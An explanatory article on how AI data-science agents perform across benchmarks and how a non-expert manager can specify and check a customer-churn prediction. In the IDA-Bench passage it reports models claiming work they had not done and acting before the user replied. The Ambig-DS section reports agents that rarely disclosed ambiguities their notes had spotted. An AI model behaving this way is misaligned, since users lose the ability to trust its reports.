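How well an agent handles big files depends partly on its harness. Some of Sun's marketing tasks used files of about a gigabyte. Smolagents, which keeps loaded tables in memory as a notebook does, did best on those tasks. Agents in the other harnesses often wrote a new script for each step, reloaded the whole file each time and ran out of time.

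Giving agents more time or more steps did little to improve their results in these tests. When Sun's team raised the limits for some of the tasks that had exceeded them, scores didn't improve significantly, and the agents mostly continued in unproductive loops. On DSAgentBench, GPT-4o completed 24.5% of the tasks with 15 actions and 25.8% with 50. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might make better use of the extra actions.

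### Longer sessions

Most people ask more than one question. The manager might exclude business customers in the third request, ask in the tenth what would change if customers had to be gone for three months to count as "leavers", and then return to the original definition. By the fifteenth request, the agent has to have kept track of which customers and which definition apply.

LongDS-Bench consists of data-analysis sessions that Xu and colleagues built from public Kaggle notebooks, with an average of 33 requests each. On average, a request depends on results from 11 requests earlier. Some requests change a definition permanently, some change it for one question only, and some restore an earlier version.

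All five models got much worse as the sessions went on. Average accuracy in the last tenth of a session was nearly 47 percentage points lower than in the first tenth. Part of the drop may be because later requests are harder. The models did best on requests that set something up, and progressively worse on those that updated a definition, changed it temporarily or restored an old one.

Between 52% and 69% of the errors, depending on the model, were related to the length of the session. The most common type was the cascade, in which the code for the current request is correct but uses a wrong result from an earlier one. If the manager's agent fails to remove business customers in the third request, every later average is wrong, even if the code for it is correct. Errors from losing earlier information were less common.

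The agents also checked less as a session went on. On average, they took about four fewer steps per request late in the session than at the start, and they relied more on tables they had already built.

To test whether a fresh start would help, the researchers cleared the agent's variables once during a session and left the conversation intact. Accuracy rose slightly in sessions that had been going badly and fell sharply in those going well. The researchers plausibly suggest that clearing the variables removes mistakes along with useful work. But they grouped the sessions by their accuracy in the run without a reset. Sessions that went badly partly through bad luck tend to do better on any second run, and lucky ones tend to do worse, so some of this pattern would appear even if resetting had no effect.

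LongDS-Bench is harder than a session with a careful user because its designers deliberately removed reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests. A manager who writes "private customers only, with the original definition of leaving" each time saves the agent from having to remember some of what the benchmark requires it to remember.

### Machine-learning competitions

The benchmarks so far mostly test whether agents can answer questions about existing data. To test whether agents can build predictive models, researchers often use Kaggle competitions. MLE-bench, from 2024, has 75 of them and compares an agent's predictions with the human competitors', so an agent can earn a gold, silver or bronze medal.

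A competition has already settled much of what the manager's request leaves open:

| Decision | In a competition | In the manager's request |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | The organisers define one outcome | "Which customers will leave" |
| Measure of success | The rules state it | Nobody has chosen one |
| Training and test data | Separate files, with the test outcomes hidden | One file, which the code has to split |
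| Meaning of the columns | The organisers usually describe it | Only the column names |
| Form of the result | A file with a fixed layout | Anything from a list to a chart |

The hidden test outcomes matter most because they keep a leak like the one in the spaceship competition from inflating the final score. The stated measure also helps if the organisers chose it well.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *MLZero* that agents have another advantage on MLE-bench. The benchmark prepares each competition's raw data with a dedicated script, so agents get orderly files. The Amazon researchers therefore tested agents on 25 unprepared datasets as well as 21 competitions from a smaller version of MLE-bench.

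The MLZero system divides the work among several specialised agents. Some examine the files, identify the task and choose a machine-learning library. Another writes the code. If the code fails, an error analyser summarises the problem and suggests a fix, and another agent looks up a suitable tutorial for the library before the next attempt.

These are the shares of runs that produced valid predictions, whether or not the predictions were good:

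| Agent | 21 prepared competitions | 25 raw datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MLZero | 86% | 92% |
| AIDE | 81% | 25% |
| Codex, general-purpose LLM | Not tested | 15% |
| Codex, reasoning LLM | Not tested | 69% |

AIDE, an agent that searches through many versions of a program, did nearly as well as MLZero on the competitions but far worse on the raw data. Its most common failure was calling library functions that don't exist. Giving AIDE tutorials raised its success rate on the raw data from 25% to 45%, and removing them from MLZero lowered its rate from 92% to 69%.

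The comparison is imperfect because the raw datasets also included harder kinds of task, such as marking objects in images, and because Fang's team designed both the benchmark and the winning system. MLZero itself did slightly better on the raw data. Still, AIDE's results are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a strong competition record can handle a folder of unprepared data.

MLZero also won six gold and two silver medals in the 21 competitions. All these results date from May 2025 and are now out of date. Even then, replacing the LLM in Codex with a reasoning model raised its success rate on the raw datasets from 15% to 69%.

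### How reliable the benchmarks are

A benchmark can mark a correct answer as wrong. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in DA-Code, one of the three benchmarks that Yan's team used. The task was to calculate purchase statistics by device and gender. The agent gave a mean price of 400.75, and the reference answer was 400.7475035663338. The benchmark counted the agent's answer as an error, although the task included no instructions about rounding.

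The same example has a second fault that the paper doesn't discuss. An agent that followed the task description exactly would have failed, because the description specifies total purchases, the average amount and the number of purchases, while the reference answer contains means, medians and standard deviations.

Pisupati's team wanted reliable tasks for studying how well LLMs criticise agents' work. They kept only the two parts of DA-Code that manual inspection had shown to be the most reliable, ran o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on them, and discarded every task that the models got right less than half the time. This left 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The filter removes hard tasks as well as faulty ones, as the team acknowledges, so a high score on the remaining 50 would be weak evidence that a model can do difficult work.

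Other benchmarks for data agents have similar problems. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) cites work on pervasive annotation errors in tests where an LLM turns questions into database queries. The teams behind the newer benchmarks checked their tasks. For CODA-BENCH, human reviewers rejected one in eight of the tasks that reached them. For DSAgentBench, two annotators independently approved 86% of the tasks at first, and the team revised the rest.

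Scoring can also be too lenient. Some of DSAgentBench's checks require a classifier to reach an accuracy or F1 of at least 0.7. If positive cases are rare, a classifier that finds none of them would still pass the accuracy check. LongDS-Bench uses an LLM to score answers, and the LLM makes some mistakes. In a blind comparison, it agreed with human judges 93% of the time, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

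Some benchmarks are also hard by design. CODA-BENCH tested each question on several LLMs, and when too many of them succeeded, another LLM made the question harder. The resulting score of 61.1% is useful for comparing agents, but it does not estimate the chance that an agent will answer an ordinary question correctly.

Public data can inflate scores. CODA-BENCH takes its reference answers from the printed output of Kaggle notebooks, which an LLM may have seen in training. Xu's team tested for memorisation in LongDS-Bench by asking models for the answers without giving them the data. Accuracy was close to zero, so the models hadn't memorised the results. They may still have learned from the notebooks how to analyse those datasets, which would help them less with a company's own file.

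## What a person still has to specify

An agent can discover that the manager's file uses semicolons and calls its outcome column "churned". It can't discover whether the company wants to send out discounts or plan next year's staffing, because that isn't in the file. Running more code doesn't settle the following decisions either:

| Decision | What code can find in the file | What a person has to say |
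|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A column that looks like an outcome | What the company will do with the predictions |
| Definition of the outcome | The values "active", "paused" and "cancelled" | Whether a paused account counts as leaving |
| Cost of each error | How many customers left | What a lost customer and a wasted discount cost |
| Meaning of a code or blank | How often it occurs | Whether it means none, unknown or not applicable |
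| Columns available for a prediction | Their names and values | When the company fills in each one |
| Cases that belong together | Repeated addresses or numbers | Whether they belong to one household |

The purpose of the analysis affects most of the other answers. The company has to know which customers will leave if it wants to send them discounts, but it needs only the total to plan staffing. For staffing, a model that gets the total right would be good enough even if it is wrong about which customers will leave.

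Even the decision to delete duplicate rows can depend on the purpose of the analysis. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the logs of a computer-based skills test for adults, in which each row records an event such as a click. Two identical rows with the same time usually mean that the software logged one action twice. But identical keypress rows can also be real typing, so whether to delete them depends on whether the researcher is studying how people type.

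People can easily overlook when each column was recorded, because all the columns are in the same table. The hip-fracture data of Shuchami and colleagues include the length of the operation, low body temperature during surgery and the minutes spent in the recovery room. A model that uses these columns can help plan rehabilitation, but doctors couldn't use it to decide how to prepare a patient for surgery, because none of those values exist before the operation.

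Data leakage can occur when related rows are split between the training and test data. Suppose each row is a phone line, and couples who share a contract cancel both lines at once. With scikit-learn's default split, if one of the two rows is in the test data, the other is in the training data about 75% of the time. A random forest can then match the two rows by contract date and address, so its test score will overstate how well it predicts cancellations in households it has never seen. Code can find rows with the same address, but dozens of unrelated students may share one, so a person has to specify which rows belong together.

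### Rewriting the manager's request

The manager typed: "predict which customers will leave, from this file". An adequate version might be:

> We want to offer a discount to private customers who would otherwise leave within three months. Each row of customers.csv is a phone line as it was on 1 September, and status_nov shows what had happened to it by 30 November. Only "cancelled" counts as leaving, not "paused". Use only rows whose type is "private". A blank under complaints means none, and -999 under age means unknown. We fill in final_invoice only after a customer leaves, and line_id is just a number, so don't use either. Lines with the same household number belong together, so test on households the model hasn't seen. A wasted discount costs us 10 euros and a lost customer 90. Show how many leavers the model finds and misses, and how many false alarms it raises. If anything is unclear,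 ask before writing code.

The program then becomes:

```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupShuffleSplit

lines = pd.read_csv("customers.csv", na_values={"age": [-999]})
lines = lines[lines["type"] == "private"].fillna({"complaints": 0})
left = lines["status_nov"] == "cancelled"
details = pd.get_dummies(lines.drop(columns=[
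    "status_nov", "final_invoice", "line_id", "household"]))
train, test = next(GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.25).split(
    details, groups=lines["household"]))
model = RandomForestClassifier().fit(details.iloc[train], left.iloc[train])
chance = model.predict_proba(details.iloc[test])[:, 1]
print(pd.crosstab(left.iloc[test], chance >= 10 / (10 + 90)))
```

| Step | With the vague request | With the adequate one |
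|---|---|---|
| Load | -999 counts as an age | -999 counts as missing |
| Choose rows | All customers | Private customers only |
| Define the outcome | Whatever the outcome column holds | "Cancelled" only |
| Choose inputs | Every other column | No final invoice, line number or household number |
| Split | By row | By household |
| Train | Random forest with default settings | The same |
| Evaluate | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Hits, misses and false alarms at a threshold of 0.1 |

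Only the training step, which most people would think of as the machine learning, stays the same. Writing the longer request requires no knowledge of Python or statistics, but it does take some experience to know to mention households.

### How much expertise a prompt can carry

The hip-fracture study shows what an LLM can do with a very complete request. Shuchami's team first built ten kinds of predictive model by hand from the records of 2,604 patients, 36.9% of whom died within a year. The best one used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The team then gave o3 a structured prompt and ran its code unedited. The code used TPOT, which automatically searches for a good combination of models, and the result was a majority vote among three models.

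These are the results without any resampling. The published rates fit a test set of 521 patients, 186 of whom died, which gives the counts on the right:

| Predictive model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision | Deaths found | Deaths missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 0.846 | 0.586 | 0.773 | 109 | 77 | 32 |
| Built by o3's code | 0.844 | 0.887 | 0.575 | 165 | 21 | 122 |

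The two models rank patients about equally well but give very different yes-or-no answers, so somebody has to weigh missed deaths against false alarms before either model can count as better. The model from o3's code found 56 more deaths and raised 90 more false alarms. That is an improvement if missing a death is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which it probably is if a flagged patient only gets an extra check-up. The paper calls this model slightly inferior, although its F1 was higher (0.698 against 0.667) and F1 was a main reason for choosing XGBoost among the manual models.

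The researchers applied a lot of expertise before o3 wrote any code. Besides choosing TPOT and modelling the prompt on their own method, they included only patients with complete clinical data, so the code didn't have to handle missing values. Every patient had either died or been observed for at least a year, so nobody counted as a survivor just because their records stopped early. The researchers took the deaths from a government registry and checked them against medical records. A hospital manager who exported last year's patients would have none of these safeguards, and o3's code might still run without errors.

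The study didn't include a run with a short prompt or a raw table, so it can't show how much each kind of preparation contributed. According to the paper, experts will still formulate the clinical question, check the data and review the generated code, and such tools could open predictive modelling to clinicians without technical training. The result supports the narrower claim that producing the modelling code takes little effort once specialists have written the specification and prepared the table.

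Hwangbo's team reached a similar position for data preparation. Their prompt for the test logs described eight steps, with sample rows, expected outputs and a list of things not to do, such as deleting missing values arbitrarily. One step corrects the timestamps, which return to zero whenever the test software restarts. If the last action before a restart was at 60 seconds and the next one is logged at 10, the rule places the restart at 60 + 10/2 = 65 seconds and the next action at 75. The log doesn't show how long the interruption lasted, so the researchers had to choose a convention, "half of the next timestamp". An instruction to "correct the timestamps" would have left that choice to the LLM.

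With the full prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2 wrote Python and R code whose output matched the researchers' own in at least 99.8% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 88%, with small differences in the timestamps. Qwen 3.5-27b made two mistakes in saving its results, which the researchers fixed by hand. The reference scripts followed the same rules as the prompt, so the test measured whether LLMs can carry out stated decisions, not whether those decisions were right. Hwangbo and colleagues leave the decisions to the researcher, and point out that nobody can write such a prompt without first exploring the data.

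### Asking, assuming or guessing

A model that receives an incomplete request can ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents into these three categories. Either of the first two would help the person who made the request. A stated assumption, such as "I counted paused accounts as leavers", takes a few seconds to correct.

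*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* suggests clarifying the request "analyze sales trends" by asking which period and region to cover, what to compare the figures with, and whether the aim is to find the best products or explain a recent dip.

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. In 51 prediction tasks, they renamed the outcome column "val_1" or "val_2" and added a false outcome under the other name. The false outcome had the same distribution of values and was usually about as easy to predict. They then prompted the agent to predict "value". The agent worked alone in one condition, and in another it could ask one question of up to 50 words, which a second LLM answered truthfully.

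| Model | Wrong column, working alone | Wrong column, one question allowed | Score, clear task | Score, working alone | Score, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

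The error rates in the first column partly reflect the test's design. The two data columns were designed so that nobody could tell which was meant, so a random choice would be wrong half the time. Real files seldom contain two such evenly matched columns, so the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong. It is more worrying that the agents almost never told the user about the ambiguity. At most 4% of final answers flagged it clearly enough for the user to correct the choice, even though the agents' working notes sometimes acknowledged it.

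When the researchers removed the measure of success from another 61 tasks but left the outcome clear, scores fell by 15% to 35%. In a task about requests for free pizza, for example, an agent gave yes-or-no answers, but the hidden measure was AUROC, which measures how well predictions rank the requests.

Telling agents when to ask questions helped only partly. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about the outcome in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal, but GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing measure of success. Instructions that encouraged questions produced many pointless ones, and 88% of the unnecessary questions Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in the outcome tasks were about style. "Ask if anything is unclear" is still worth adding to a request, but Stoisser and colleagues sensibly advise users to state the outcome, the measure and the form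 of the answer themselves.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

A detailed request helps only if it is correct. In *AssistedDS*, Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models hints about ten invented datasets. Helpful hints were to add a useful column, such as a song's tempo when predicting its popularity, and harmful hints were to remove an important one. All three models followed every hint when given only helpful ones. When given only harmful hints, o4-mini followed 60%, GPT-4o 91% and GPT-4o-mini all of them. Predictions got worse by up to 32%.

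Whether this is a fault is debatable. If the manager says not to use a customer's age, there may be a legal reason, and a model that ignored the instruction would be worse. But the experiment shows that a model can write a user's mistaken belief into the code without objecting. The three models are old, and newer ones may object more often. It would be safer to write "I think complaints don't matter, please check" than "leave out complaints".

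Good guidance wasn't always enough for the models of 2025 either. For *IDA-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned 25 Kaggle notebooks into conversations in which an LLM played the user and passed on the notebook author's reasoning step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, each matching or beating the notebook author's result on 40% of the tasks.

The models failed in different ways. Claude tended to go ahead without waiting for the user, and in one case submitted its results before the user could suggest an improvement. Gemini kept asking for approval, sometimes until it hit the limit of 30 rounds. Li and colleagues also found models reporting work they hadn't done. For example, Claude said it had optimised settings that it had simply picked. Xu and colleagues found that guidance given early in longer sessions can get lost.

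### People working with models

If people supply something that models lack, people working with models should beat models alone. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, an overlapping group of researchers (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran a ten-day contest with 17 prediction challenges from fields such as insurance and healthcare. The 80 participants formed 29 teams and could use any AI tools. The researchers later ran models on the same challenges without human help.

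A team's score depended on its rank in each challenge. First place earned 1, last place earned slightly more than 0, and a team that skipped the challenge got 0.

| Entrant | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Best human team, with AI tools | 0.860 |
| MorphMind, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.510 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.5, single-shot | 0.415 |
| GPT-4o, single-shot | 0.183 |
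| Median team | 0.156 |

The best agent would have come ninth. The stronger teams reported that they diagnosed problems themselves and left the coding to the AI. Some compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges. Others added lenders' rules about credit risk, or rejected a model with a slightly better validation score because they suspected it wouldn't perform as well on new data.

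Several features of the contest favoured the human teams. They had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, while each agent had ten minutes. The researchers had also invented the data so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the field. Every team could use AI, so the contest can't support the paper's claim that people and AI together beat people alone. The median is also misleading, because a team that finished in the middle of every challenge would have scored about 0.5, so many teams must have skipped challenges. The contest is fairly good evidence that skilled people can still improve on an agent, but poor evidence of how much.

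Most of those participants presumably knew some data science. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested people who mostly didn't. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, or with ordinary web resources. The 487 consultants in the analysis each did two of three tasks, which the designers had made too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone. The table shows how far they fell short of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI:

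| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Write code to clean and combine two tables | 63 points | 14 points |
| Answer questions about statistics and models | 32 points | 12 points |
| Build and judge a model of football results | 43 points | 26 points |

The coding task, where ChatGPT helped most, came with detailed instructions on handling missing, junk and duplicate data. The designers included them to separate skill at writing code from knowledge of which cleaning steps to take. The football task left more of the method to the consultants, and ChatGPT closed much less of the gap. This fits the idea that specifying the method is harder than writing the code, though the tasks also differed in other ways, including their scoring rules.

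Afterwards, the consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better on technical questions when they worked without it. They had also become more confident that it could solve problems it could not solve. A user who gets good code this way may therefore become worse at judging the next program.

In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025) followed 36 graduate students who used Google's Gemini for four data-analysis assignments in early 2025. When students had plenty of time, technical experience predicted who did well, but familiarity with AI and self-rated communication skills did not. The experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used Gemini to improve their plans, while novices mostly used it to get past the latest error message. The class was small, and because experience wasn't randomly assigned, its apparent effect may come from something else, such as interest in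 the subject. A live demonstration seemed to improve students' prompts more than their ability to judge the results.

### Is the specification the expertise?

One reading of this evidence is that the expertise lies in writing a detailed specification, and an LLM replaces only the programming. The hip-fracture team and Hwangbo's team both had to understand their data thoroughly before they could write prompts that worked. The consultants gained most when somebody else had written the cleaning rules. On this view, a beginner who copies an expert's prompt relies on the expert's decisions and will struggle once the data differ.

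The opposing view is that better models increasingly fill in missing details themselves. In Luo and colleagues' contest, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o with the same kind of prompt. A good model may guess from general knowledge that a company fills in a final invoice only after a customer leaves. When it can't guess, it can ask, and in Stoisser's tests a single question recovered much of the loss. Those tests covered models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced.

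The two views are partly compatible, because knowing which questions to ask is a different skill from answering them. A data scientist knows to ask about households, paused accounts and the cost of a wasted discount, but needs the manager, who can answer all three without any training. A model that reliably asked the right questions would therefore take over much of what experts now put into a prompt. The published tests don't show that reliability yet, so for now the user has to raise these points. Even if a model asked all the right questions, sometimes nobody would know the answer, for instance what a lost customer costs, and somebody would have to find out or choose a figure.

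### Checks a non-expert can make

Before any code runs, the manager can ask the chatbot to list its assumptions and say whether each comes from the request, the file or a guess. The guesses need the most careful reading. The manager can also send the same request in a new chat and compare the results. If one program counts 1,000 leavers and the other 1,400, the request has left a definition open. Matching counts are weaker evidence that the request is complete, since both programs may rest on the same wrong guess.

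The program should also print how many rows it read, how many remain after each step and how many customers had left. The manager can check these counts with the billing department, which probably knows the true figures. The manager can also pick three familiar customers, including one who left and one with a blank or odd value, and follow them from the file through the prepared table to the prediction. This takes ten minutes and can expose shifted columns, bad joins and misread codes.

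If the chatbot reports tuning the model or correcting for rare outcomes, the manager should ask for a line of code that prints the setting rather than another explanation. For a scikit-learn model, `print(model.get_params())` shows the settings actually used.

A further check is to see which columns the predictions depend on. With the names from the rewritten program:

```python
from sklearn.inspection import permutation_importance

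result = permutation_importance(
    model, details.iloc[test], left.iloc[test], scoring="roc_auc")
print(pd.Series(result.importances_mean, details.columns).nlargest(10))
```

Permutation importance shuffles one column at a time and measures how far the AUROC falls. For each of the columns that cause the largest drops, the manager should ask whether the company would know that value on the day of the prediction. A column that causes a far larger drop than the rest is suspicious, and the person who fills it in can usually explain why.

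The model should also beat whatever the company does now. If the sales team already calls everyone who has complained twice, the results should compare that rule with the model. The rule may find nearly as many of the customers who leave, and everybody understands it.

The most convincing check is for the manager to save today's predictions in a dated file and compare them with what customers have done three months later. If the company sends discounts in the meantime, some of the flagged customers will stay because of the discount, and the model will look wrong when it was right. So the company should leave a random group of flagged customers without the offer. Comparing the two groups also shows whether the discount works, which a model trained on the old file could not show.
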